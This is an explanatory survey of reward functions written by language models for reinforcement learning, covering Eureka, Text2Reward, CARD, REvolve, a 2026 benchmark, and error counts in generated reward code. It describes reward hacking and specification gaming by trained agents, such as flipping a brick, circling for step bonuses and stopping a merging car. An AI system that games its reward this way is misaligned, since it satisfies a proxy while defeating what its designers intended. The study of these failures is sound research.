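# Reward functions written by language models for reinforcement learning: decomposition, verification and specification errors

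## What is a reward function, and what counts as an error in one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and the reward function is the code that computes it at each step. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models. For most of the field's history, people wrote reward functions by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% considered the results sub-optimal. The paper presents a system, also called Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward code and revises it after training. Much similar work has followed.

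### States, actions and return

In one example task, a robot arm should pick up a cube from a table and hold it at a target height for two seconds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of systems that write rewards automatically, uses this task to define its terms, and this section uses it too.

The simulator divides time into short steps. At each step, the state records the joint angles, the position of the cube and whether the fingers grip it. The robot takes an action, such as setting a velocity for each joint. The simulator then computes the next state, and the reward function returns a number. The standard mathematical model of this set-up is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, I, R, γ). S and A are the sets of states and actions, T gives the probability of each next state, I is the distribution of starting states, R is the reward function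 and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy, written π, is the rule that chooses actions; it assigns a probability to each action in each state. One run of the task is an episode, and the return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return, averaged over starting positions and chance. Training searches for a policy with a high J(π). In this basic form of the method, the reward is the robot's only information about what the task is for, so a requirement that never changes the reward does not affect what the robot learns.

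### Sparse and dense rewards

The most direct reward for the cube task is 1 when the arm has held the cube for two seconds and 0 otherwise. This is called a sparse reward. It matches the task closely, but random arm movements almost never grasp and lift a cube, so nearly every early episode returns zero and gives the learner no information about which attempts were better.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, encountered this problem on a longer task, in which a simulated arm had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward only for the finished stack, the agents made no progress. They learned the whole task once the team added rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1.0 for stacking, and terms that grew smoothly as the gripper neared the brick and the brick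 neared its place. The sparse reward worked when episodes began partway along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so it rewarded the right outcome but made exploration too difficult from the usual starting point.

A reward that gives graded feedback along the way is called dense. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, from a robot simulator, has a success test and a dense reward side by side. An attempt succeeds if the cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal and the robot is nearly still. The dense reward is a sum of four terms:

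- 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in metres from gripper to cube. This gives 0.24 at 20 cm, 0.54 at 10 cm and 1 at zero distance.
- 1 for a grasp.
- The same kind of distance term from cube to goal, which counts only during a grasp.
- A term for stillness, which counts only when the cube is in place.

On success the function returns a flat 5, more than the 4 that the terms can reach together.

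Each such term is a reward component, and the usual general form is a weighted sum:

R = Σ wₖrₖ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … 

For the cube, the components might be reaching, lifting and holding, and each weight wₖ sets how much its component counts. The task description does not fix these weights. Another simulator, robosuite, gives up to 1 for reaching a cube, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* uses weights of 1.5 for approaching the cube, 30 for lifting it, and 10 and 20 for coarse and fine tracking of the target position. Lifting therefore counts as much as reaching in one environment and twenty times as much in the other, though the tasks are similar. A review of the field, *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists what a designer has to get right in this form: the choice of features, their signs, their magnitudes and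 the conflicts between them. It adds that a term that looks reasonable alone may stop helping once it interacts with the others.

### The objective, the score and the reward

The objective, the benchmark score and the reward are easy to confuse. The objective is what the designer wants, such as for a robot arm to pick up a cube and hold it for two seconds, presumably without damaging the table. The benchmark score is an independent measure of how well a trained policy meets that objective. If the arm picks up and holds the cube for two seconds in eight out of ten test episodes, the score is 0.8. The reward is the number that training maximises. Many environments also come with a human-written reward, called the reference reward, which researchers withhold from the language model when they ask it to write its own.

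Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the relation between score and reward into a search problem. Their interest was in animals: evolution selects for reproductive fitness, but what an animal learns from during its life is food, pain or curiosity. They called a reward function optimal if an agent that learns from it achieves the highest expected fitness. In the notation of later work,

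R* ∈ argmax E[F(A_M(R))], over all R in 𝓡

where 𝓡 is the set of candidate reward functions, A_M(R) is the policy that the learning procedure A produces in environment M under reward R, and F is the fitness. For Singh and colleagues F scored the agent's whole history, learning period included, and the expectation ran over a distribution of environments. In the work on language models F scores the trained policy, and in practice it is the benchmark score.

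In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the best reward function R was not the fitness function F itself. An agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, those that rewarded the agent only for not being hungry did very poorly. The best function also penalised thirst, by 0.04 while the agent was hungry, and every function that beat the best fitness-based one had some penalty of this sort. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because some functions made being not thirsty so rewarding that the agent did not eat often enough.

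A reward can therefore differ from the benchmark score without being wrong, and a good one often has to, so reading the two side by side won't show whether the reward is good. Whether it is good also depends partly on the learner. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward can perform very differently under another algorithm or other training settings. The formula also treats the benchmark score, F, as given. If F is a poor measure of the objective, the reward that solves the problem may still produce a policy nobody wanted.

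### Four kinds of error

Some reward code crashes because, for example, it refers to a cube-height variable that the simulator does not provide or adds two arrays of incompatible shapes. These errors are easy to catch. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, run each generated function on dummy inputs before training and send any error back to the model, for up to three retries. Ma and colleagues sample 16 functions at a time and found that, in every environment they considered, at least one function in the first batch ran.

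Other code runs but computes the wrong quantity. Suppose the lifting term uses the height of the gripper instead of the height of the cube. The arm can then earn the reward by raising the gripper without the cube. Popov and colleagues made a similar error in a grasping reward. They intended to reward the agent when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, assuming that only a grasp could put it there, but they measured the height from the wrong reference point on the brick. The agent flipped the brick over and collected the reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, identify the point as the brick's bottom face, which the flip turned upwards.

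Even when every component measures exactly what it should, bad weights can make the total reward favour the wrong behaviour. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a simulator tutorial, ends the episode when the cube is high enough and adds a bonus of 100. Suppose a similar reward also gives 1 per step for keeping the gripper next to the cube. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, hovering there forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the bonus were only 50, the best policy would be to hover and never lift. Popov and colleagues also saw something similar when some agents did not stack the bricks, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Potential-based shaping, a special form of extra reward, leaves the best policy unchanged, but most designers use plain bonuses, which don't have this guarantee.

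Finally, a reward can match the written task but miss the intent. "Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker" doesn't specify how the arm should move. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the example of a hold that succeeds while the arm repeatedly jerks, which a human rater might score 2 out of 5 for naturalness. The code and weights follow the description, but the description is incomplete, as task descriptions usually are.

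These kinds of error are not always easy to tell apart. Popov and colleagues treat the flipped brick as a slip in the calculation, while Krakovna and colleagues treat it as the result of a specification that was too broad. A fuller specification would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the brick underneath. The right classification depends on what the designer intended when writing the line, and with generated code the prompt may be the only record of that.

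Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) classify reward errors differently in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Their "misweighting" is the bad-weights error described above. An ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average vehicle speed in place of commute time. A scope error measures the right quantity over too small a region, such as traffic on highways only. Ontological and scope errors can both occur in code that does exactly what its author meant it to do, so here they usually count as rewards that miss the intent.

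All of these except the crash are silent errors. The Python interpreter checks whether an operation is possible, not whether it is the right one. The training algorithm accepts any sequence of ordinary numbers and adjusts the agent's behavior to increase the total. If it succeeds, the reward curve rises in much the same way for a bad reward as for a good one. Wang and colleagues describe a generated function for a grid world in which the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward move. The agent accumulated a high reward by walking in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time.

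The success rate revealed that error, and a good benchmark metric will often reveal a wrong quantity or a bad weight too. A mismatch with intent is harder to find because the metric may omit the same requirement as the reward. For example, the jerking arm still completes its two-second hold, so it counts as a success.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designer intended. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises the idea by treating the reward used in training as a proxy for a true reward. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises expected return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward.

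In symbols, there are policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room has a true value of 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is incomplete but safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another under the proxy while having a lower true value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the true values are 1 and 2 respectively.

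Safe proxies of this sort are rare. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the policy's discounted number of visits. When the set of policies includes every possible mixture of actions, a small shift in those visits can almost always raise the value under one reward and lower it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that over this set a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically. For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. This is their second theorem as corrected in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026).

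Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is strict. A proxy fails it if any harmful change of policy exists, even one that training may never find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by what training produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has lower true reward than a base policy chosen for comparison, such as typical human driving in a traffic task.

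How often training on a flawed proxy lowers the true reward depends on the proxy and on the strength of the learner. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies for traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game, and training on five of them led to a drop in true reward. In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a highway, and the proxy rewarded average speed although the true aim was short commutes. Using this same proxy, small neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the merging car on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast and left that car's passengers stuck.

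## How does a language model write a reward function?

A language model can judge the agent's behaviour directly, choose the numbers in a formula that people have written, or write the whole reward function as code. Researchers tried all three in 2023, and most later systems have used code. The choice of method affects which errors can occur and how easy they are to find.

### How much freedom the model gets

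*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3 to give the reward directly. The prompt contains a description of the task, the user's aim (as a phrase or a few examples), a written account of one episode, and a question about whether the agent's behaviour fits the aim. A small program converts the answer to 1 or 0, which the agent receives as its reward. In one test, the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. The agent had to learn to refuse as a particular user would, for example whenever the offer was below 30%. One example with a short explanation was enough for GPT-3 to label new offers accurately. Without the explanation, accuracy fell by about 32% on average. Across all the games tested, agents trained this way were on average 35% more accurate than the baselines.

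Having the language model judge behaviour directly suits aims that are hard to put into a formula, such as being a "versatile" negotiator. But the model has to do this throughout training, which takes a lot of computation when a robot simulator runs for millions of steps. There is also no reward code to inspect for the cause of a wrong score.

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the model much less to do. They wrote a library of simple terms by hand and combined them as

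R = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here rᵢ is the gap between the robot's present state and a target ψᵢ, nᵢ converts that gap to a non-negative number, and wᵢ is the weight. For a robot that should raise its body to a certain height, r is the present height minus ψ. GPT-4 first uses a fixed template to rewrite the user's request as a description of the motion, then turns that description into function calls that set the targets and weights. Without training a policy, a planner called MuJoCo MPC works out a short sequence of good actions at every control step, so the user can watch the robot and type corrections straight away. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the model picked from ready-made skills.

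People wrote the terms, so the model cannot make a coding mistake inside one, but it can still choose the wrong term, target or weight. The library also limits which tasks are possible. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) adapted this approach as a baseline in *Text2Reward* but could apply it to only two of their tasks in the ManiSkill2 simulator. The other tasks involved objects whose surfaces are too complex to describe with a single point, such as an office chair.

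In Text2Reward, GPT-4 writes the whole reward function in Python, including if-else conditions. The prompt describes the environment as Python classes, which specify, for example, that a robot has a gripper position and a cube has a velocity. It also lists the usual parts of a manipulation reward, such as the distance from gripper to object. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and revises the code. This feedback cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards matched or outperformed expert-written rewards.

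In one version of Text2Reward, the prompt also includes an expert's reward function for the most similar other task. The published code for two cube tasks suggests that the model relies heavily on this example. The expert reward for moving a cube to a goal gives 5 for success and 1 for a grasp, while the expert reward for lifting a cube gives 2.25 and 0.25. GPT-4's rewards swap these values, with 5 and 1 for lifting and 2.25 and 0.25 for moving. The model seems to have copied the weights from the other task's expert reward, although Xie and colleagues take the changed weights in the moving reward as a sign that language models can tune such numbers.

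### The five stages of iterative reward design

A first draft often fails, or succeeds in the wrong way. When Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, it did so the wrong way up. A user who had watched the video typed that the torso should be the other way round, and the model rewrote the reward. Iterative reward design is this loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating it and revising the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides it into five stages:

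1. **Generation.** The model writes one or more candidate rewards from the task description and information about the environment. From the second round on, it also has feedback on earlier attempts.
2. **Verification.** A program checks the candidates before any training. In this benchmark, a function has to run for one step within 60 seconds and return finite numbers of the right shape.
3. **Policy training.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy under each surviving candidate.
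4. **Evaluation.** The system measures how well each policy did, using the benchmark score, a person's opinion or the rating of a vision-language model.
5. **Selection.** One or more candidates go forward to the next round.

In one example from the benchmark, a robot arm has to press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, and all eight passed verification. Their differences showed only after training, when the policy trained under the best one succeeded 89% of the time and the policy trained under the worst never succeeded.

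### Eureka step by step

Eureka is the system that most later work builds on or compares itself with. Its prompt first assigns the model the role of reward engineer and states the task, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible. The prompt then includes the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations, which shows the available variables and their names. A script removes the rest of the code, including any existing reward. The prompt ends with formatting tips. The function should use only variables from the environment and return each component as well as the total. If a component passes through a function such as an exponential, it should have its own "temperature", a number that sets how quickly the component falls off.

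For the cube task, a reward in this format might look like this:

```python
def compute_reward(gripper_pos, cube_pos, goal_height):
    reach_temp = 10.0
    lift_temp = 20.0
    gap = torch.norm(gripper_pos - cube_pos, dim=-1)
    height_error = torch.abs(goal_height - cube_pos[:, 2])
    reach = torch.exp(-reach_temp * gap)
    lift = torch.exp(-lift_temp * height_error)
    total = 0.3 * reach + 0.7 * lift
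    return total, {"reach": reach, "lift": lift}
```

Both components range from 0 to 1. The reach component is 0.37 when the gripper is 10 cm from the cube, and the lift component is 0.37 when the cube is 5 cm from the goal height.

Eureka samples 16 such functions independently, trains one policy under each, and grades the policies with the benchmark score. The reward with the best policy goes into the next prompt, and the model writes 16 new versions of it. The search stops after five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each task, so each task took up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 policy trainings. They then trained five new policies under the final reward to evaluate it.

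A benchmark score alone doesn't tell the model which part of a reward to change. Eureka therefore records the value of every component at intervals during training and puts the numbers into the next prompt as text. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection. The prompt gives three rules for using the numbers:

- If the success rate is always near zero, rewrite the whole function.
- If a component hardly changes during training, the algorithm cannot optimise it as written. Change its scale or temperature, rewrite it or remove it.
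- If a component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

Suppose the goal in the code above is 20 cm above the resting cube. The lift component then starts at exp(−20 × 0.2), or about 0.02, and raising the cube by one centimetre adds 0.004. If the policy never learns to lift, the logged value stays near 0.02 at every checkpoint. Following the second rule, the model might lower the temperature to 5, and the same centimetre would then add about 0.02. The prompt keeps only the latest reward and its reflection, so the model has no record of what it tried two rounds earlier.

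Ma and colleagues tested Eureka with GPT-4 on 29 simulated tasks. They report that it outperformed the human-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties. In their detailed results, Eureka did as well as or better than the human rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks, made up of all nine in one suite and 15 of 20 in the other. Eureka had an advantage because it chose its rewards using the same score later used to grade them, but the training settings had been tuned for the human rewards.

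Removing reward reflection, so that the feedback contained only the benchmark score, lowered the average normalised score on the nine-task suite by 28.6%. Revision also helped, as two rounds of 16 functions gave better results than writing 32 at once. When Ma and colleagues started the search from the human reward on several tasks, the result beat both that reward and ordinary Eureka. They suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

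A reward function can do well in this process and still contain mistakes. The paper's main code example is for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. One of the later edits adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The penalty applies when the angular speed ω is above 0.5, and its size is exp(−5(ω − 0.5)). This is close to 1 just above the threshold but less than 0.01 at a speed of 1.5, so the hand can avoid most of the penalty by spinning the object faster. Neither an error message nor the variable name, `angular_velocity_penalty`, reveals the mistake.

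### What later systems changed

Eureka keeps one reward from each round and discards the other 15, even though a reward with a slightly lower score may contain a useful idea. *REvolve* (2024) keeps a population of rewards instead. GPT-4 produces new ones by altering an existing reward or combining two. REvolve divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately, and a new reward joins an island only if it scores at least as well as the island's average. The system is meant for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to express as a number. People watch pairs of videos and say which they prefer, and an Elo rating, as in chess, turns these preferences into a score. Their written comments go into GPT-4's prompt.

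*RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the rewards in a tree, in which each branch is a series of revisions. It decides which branch to extend using Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. The method favours branches that have scored well but also tries those it has rarely visited, so the search can return to an earlier reward if the current branch stops improving. The model also gets an instruction for each revision, such as to change the structure, change only the weights or borrow from one of the best rewards so far. These techniques don't reduce the number of policies to train, which *RF-Agent* lists as its main limitation.

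*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system designed to reduce the computation needed to design a reward. The language model writes one reward per round instead of 16 and makes two rounds of revisions instead of five. An ordinary program, rather than a language model, writes the feedback, which includes the training curve, the total for each component, and a step-by-step comparison of the best and worst attempts. CARD can also skip training for a revised reward that fails a check on stored trajectories. On 10 of 12 manipulation tasks, its rewards were comparable to or better than those written by experts.

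Eureka also needs somebody to write the benchmark score, which can be difficult. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which doesn't need that score. A language model takes a written description of the robot and the task, proposes ways to measure success, and writes code for them, producing three separate "analysers". After each round of training, every analyser ranks the policies, and the reward whose policy is ranked first most often goes forward.

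Cardenoso and Caarls claim that LEARN-Opt performs comparably to or better than Eureka, but the result depends on whether one compares the best rewards or the average ones. They ran each system ten times on each of five tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. The best of the ten LEARN-Opt rewards beat the best Eureka reward on three tasks and the simulator's own reward on four. The average LEARN-Opt reward was worse than the simulator's own on all five tasks when they trained policies with new random seeds, and it beat the average Eureka reward on only two. On a task where a four-legged robot has to run, policies trained with the simulator's reward reached a mean speed of 7.04, compared with 8.07 for the best LEARN-Opt reward and 5.30 for the average one.

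Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best of the ten using metrics they had written themselves. Each search runs without a human-written score, but getting the headline result requires one. When they gave the same metrics to LEARN-Opt during the search, the average speed in the running task rose from 5.30 to 7.01 and the runs varied much less. LEARN-Opt is also meant to work without the simulator's source code, but the written descriptions in these experiments drew partly on that code. Cardenoso and Caarls disclose most of this, and report that the average run fails and that several runs are necessary.

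### Six methods on nearly equal budgets

These systems were tested with different language models, simulators and training settings, so their published results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, runs six of them in one framework: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, CARD, R\* and RDA. R\* extends Eureka and can move a component from one reward into another without calling the language model. RDA uses a vision-language model's rating in place of the benchmark score. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates, or 40 policies in total. The 21 simulated tasks included ten with a robot arm, five simple control problems (mostly locomotion), four in which a robot assists a person and two with a humanoid.

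REvolve led in every group of tasks except the humanoid ones, where RDA did better. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty.

The comparison is fairer than earlier ones, but it isn't perfectly even. CARD trained only four policies per search and ran on only two of the four groups of tasks. It did worse than the others, though by less than one would expect from a tenfold difference in training. Eureka and REvolve had eight candidates per round instead of their usual 16, and RF-Agent had five rounds instead of 11. REvolve also used three islands instead of 13, and an automatic score replaced the human preferences that were one of its main ideas. Its lead is therefore evidence for keeping a population of rewards, but is not evidence for or against human feedback. The benchmark used only one model to write rewards, and another model might produce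 a different ranking.

The benchmark team also built two methods by adding a few simple choices to RDA, such as keeping the policy from the point in training when its own reward was highest. These methods ranked first and second overall, ahead of REvolve, after a search over only 24 configurations. Most of the other design choices the team tested had no clear benefit.

All the methods gained less from later rounds than from early ones, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the model mainly adjusts the coefficients after the first round or two. The later rounds also didn't bring the rewards closer to the human-written reference rewards, as measured by EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences due to potential-based shaping. On the ten robot-arm tasks, the generated rewards started at a distance of 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference reward, compared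 with 0.65 for random rewards, and moved slightly further away over five rounds. Closeness to the reference reward had almost no relation to the benchmark score.

### Wide search or deep search

A search with a fixed budget of C candidate reward functions can be wide, with many candidates in a few rounds, or deep, with a few candidates in many rounds. If the model writes K candidates in each of N rounds, then C = K × N. When K = C, the model writes every candidate at once and gets no feedback. When K = 1, it revises a single reward function over C rounds.

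*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests this by running Eureka on the ten robot-arm tasks. With 16 candidates, the way they were divided into rounds made no real difference on seven tasks. On three harder tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up an object and placing it), a single round of 16 did worst and more rounds helped. Fewer rounds seemed to work better for pushing an object, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

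With 80 candidates, even this pattern mostly disappeared. A single round of 80 did about as well on average as ten rounds of eight. The team also tried making each round smaller than the last (40, 20, 10, 5 and 5 candidates) and the reverse. The average success rate changed by no more than 0.03 in any comparison.

This differs from what Ma and colleagues found in 2023, when two rounds of 16 clearly beat one round of 32. The newer experiment used a much stronger model, which may write a good reward on the first attempt more often. Many of its tasks were also easy enough that almost any arrangement solved them. Both experiments used the benchmark score to select the best reward, and a wide search of 80 candidates is of little use without a reliable way to tell which one is best.

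### What a search costs

Most systems have to train a policy to find out whether a reward works, and here that means about 40 policies per search. On most tasks each policy trained for one million steps, so a search used 40 million. The totals in the benchmark, which include the team's own two methods, work out roughly as follows:

| Tasks | Searches | Total computing time | Per search |
|---|---|---|---|
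| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 800 | 4,200 hours on 8 CPU cores | 5 hours |
| Simple control (MuJoCo) | 400 | 1,400 hours on 8 CPU cores | 3.5 hours |
| Assistance (Assistax) | 214 | 1,600 GPU hours | 7.5 GPU hours |
| Humanoid (HumanoidBench) | 93 | 2,200 GPU hours | 24 GPU hours |

The language model adds about 130 calls and 1.5 million tokens per search. The total compute is moderate for a research group, but only if the simulator is fast. Xie and colleagues used ManiSkill2 without optimising it for speed, and training one policy took between half an hour and ten hours. At that rate, training 40 policies one after another would take between 20 and 400 hours.

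## What kinds of mistakes appear in generated reward code, and how often?

A reward function can be the best one found in a long search and still contain a mistake, so benchmark scores don't show how common mistakes are. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues looked for mistakes by reading the code of 49 reward functions that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, had written for 13 simulated tasks. Nine were MiniGrid puzzles, in which an agent moves around a small grid with keys, doors and other objects. The other four were MuJoCo tasks, in which an arm reaches for a target or a robot runs. The team trained a policy under each function for a short trial, and the model revised the function if the policy's success rate was below 95%.

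Wang and colleagues took their 49 functions from those that went through revision, and gave each one a label for its main fault:

- **Reward flooding:** 23 functions (47%). Small repeated bonuses add up to more than the reward for finishing the task.
- **Misuse of the environment's semantics or interface:** 17 functions (35%). The code misreads what an action or variable means, or uses a variable that doesn't exist.
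- **Rare or mixed cases:** 9 functions (18%). In one of them the bonuses were too small to guide learning. The other eight had several faults or no clear one.

Interface mistakes were the main problem in MiniGrid, and flooding was the main problem in MuJoCo. The prompts may partly explain this difference. The MuJoCo prompt steered the model towards bonuses for getting closer to a target, which an agent can collect at almost every step. The MiniGrid prompt recommended one-time bonuses for events such as picking up a key.

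### Reward flooding in numbers

The key-and-door puzzle in which a generated reward led the agent to walk in circles is called DoorKey, and that function was for its 8×8 version. The faulty part amounts to two lines:

```python
if action == 2:              # move forward
    shaped_reward += 0.02
```

According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the puzzle's official documentation, the environment's own reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) for success and 0 for failure. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the step limit for the 8×8 grid as 640 and describes a direct solution that takes 18 steps. The reward for that solution is 1 − 0.9 × 18/640, or about 0.975.

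Suppose half of the agent's actions are forward moves, as in the tightest circle, where the agent turns after every forward move. Solving the puzzle in 18 steps then returns 0.975 plus nine bonuses of 0.02, or 1.15. Circling until time runs out returns 320 bonuses of 0.02, or 6.4.

Discounting changes this comparison a lot. Wang and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, so a bonus 300 steps away counts for only 5% of its undiscounted value.

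| Behaviour | Return, no discounting | Return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve in 18 steps, half of them forward | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| Circle for 640 steps, half of them forward | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Circle for 640 steps, four in five forward | 10.2 | 1.6 |
| Choose "forward" 640 times | 12.8 | 2.0 |

The last row is possible if the code checks only the action number, because an agent that pushes against a wall is still choosing "forward". With discounting, the tightest circle earns about as much reward as solving the puzzle, and wider circles earn more. The circle is also much easier to find because it earns reward from the first episode, whereas agents trained on the environment's own reward solved this puzzle only 2.3% of the time.

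The model wrote this function even though the prompt asked for one-time bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5 and warned against continuous rewards. The size limit would not have prevented the problem, because a bonus of 0.01 at every step gives a discounted return of 1.0 over the episode, while solving the puzzle with the same bonus on forward moves gives about 0.9.

Flooding can also be a small part of a mostly sensible function. Another function for the same puzzle paid 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, once each, but it also paid 0.01 per step for holding the key. Its policy reached 29% success in the trial run. The one-time bonuses in such functions follow this pattern:

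```python
if has_key and not state["had_key"]:
    shaped_reward += 0.2
    state["had_key"] = True
```

Here `state` is a small memory that lasts for one episode. Without the last line, the agent would collect 0.2 at every step while it held the key.

### Code that misreads the environment

MiniGrid numbers its actions: 0 is turn left, 1 is turn right and 2 is move forward. It also numbers the directions an agent can face: 0 is right, 1 is down, 2 is left and 3 is up. Some of the generated functions confused action numbers with directions. A function with this mistake might contain these lines:

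```python
if action == 0:              # intended: move right
    shaped_reward += 0.05
```

The agent can now collect a reward of 0.05 per step by turning left on the spot. A misread interface caused this flooding, so the boundary between the two labels is partly a matter of judgement.

Other functions used fields that the environment doesn't provide. Whether this causes a crash depends on a detail of Python:

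```python
if info.get("door_unlocked", False):
    shaped_reward += 0.25
```

If `info` has no field called `door_unlocked`, the expression `info["door_unlocked"]` stops the program with an error, and a trial run on dummy inputs will catch it. `info.get("door_unlocked", False)` returns False instead, so the program keeps running and the agent never receives the bonus. The function for DoorKey that Wang and colleagues print in full reads its fields with `info.get`, which is normally good defensive programming.

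Describing the interface completely seems to remove the interface errors that a program can detect. In a further test, Wang and colleagues gave the model the meaning of every object and action number, a list of the guaranteed fields and an instruction to use no others. With this prompt, the automatic check found no errors in the 80 functions from Claude Haiku 4.5 or the 76 from Claude Opus 5. It rejected 29 attempts by a third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, but mostly for other reasons. In 14 cases it could not find a function in the answer, and in 11 the code imported forbidden modules. The check would still accept a function that treats turning as moving, because that code runs.

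*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises its own code and prompts and that found a similar remedy without human help. One of its test areas is reward design for robots. There, the system added to its prompt a list of the environment's attributes and an instruction to use only those, which guards against invented variables.

Giving the model more information does not always help, though. Wang and colleagues also gave it short text descriptions of events, such as a door opening. On KeyCorridor, another MiniGrid puzzle, removing these descriptions raised success after revision from 55% to 87%, with five runs in each condition. Some of the descriptions were apparently about progress with irrelevant objects, and the model had based rewards on them. The size of the effect is uncertain because results on this puzzle vary widely between runs.

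Robot simulators have interface problems of their own. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) examines learning environments that language models wrote in full, including the observations as well as the reward, and that ran without producing a usable policy. In some of those for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the reward was meant to pay for speed along a fixed direction, the x-axis of the simulated world. The observations gave velocity relative to the robot's own body. If ψ is the angle between the robot's heading and the x-axis, the correct conversion on flat ground is

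v_x = v_forward cos ψ − v_left sin ψ

The generated code left this step unclear, so the reward could be using speed relative to the body instead of progress along the x-axis. The two are equal while the robot faces along the axis. After a turn of 90 degrees, a robot running straight ahead at 2 metres per second makes no progress along the axis, but the faulty reward still counts 2 metres per second, so a robot running in a circle gets as much reward as one running down the track at the same speed.

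Sign errors are just as easy to overlook. In Eureka's main code example, the penalty for spinning an object too fast shrinks as the object spins faster, because its exponent effectively has the wrong sign.

### What the counts measure

The 47% and 35% are shares of the functions that went through revision. They don't measure how likely a newly written function is to contain a mistake, because functions that worked on the first try never entered the sample. Some functions in the sample may also have had no mistakes. On some puzzles no method got above 1% success, so even a good reward function would have gone through revision. The two running tasks have no success test, so every function written for them went through revision.

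Wang and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, without a second group of human raters. They then had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label the same functions, and its labels matched theirs on 35 of the 49. The model identified all 17 interface errors but only 15 of the 23 cases of flooding, and put the other eight among the rare or mixed cases. The interface label therefore looks fairly reliable, while the distinction between flooding and other badly sized bonuses is less clear. All 49 functions came from one small model, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes or a different mix of them.

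*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) comes closer to an overall failure rate. It examines the reward functions that two automatic systems, Eureka and URDP, generated for 20 tasks with dexterous robot hands, and it sorts them by what happened in training:

| Outcome in training | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and success both stay near zero | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| Reward is high but the policy fails the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |

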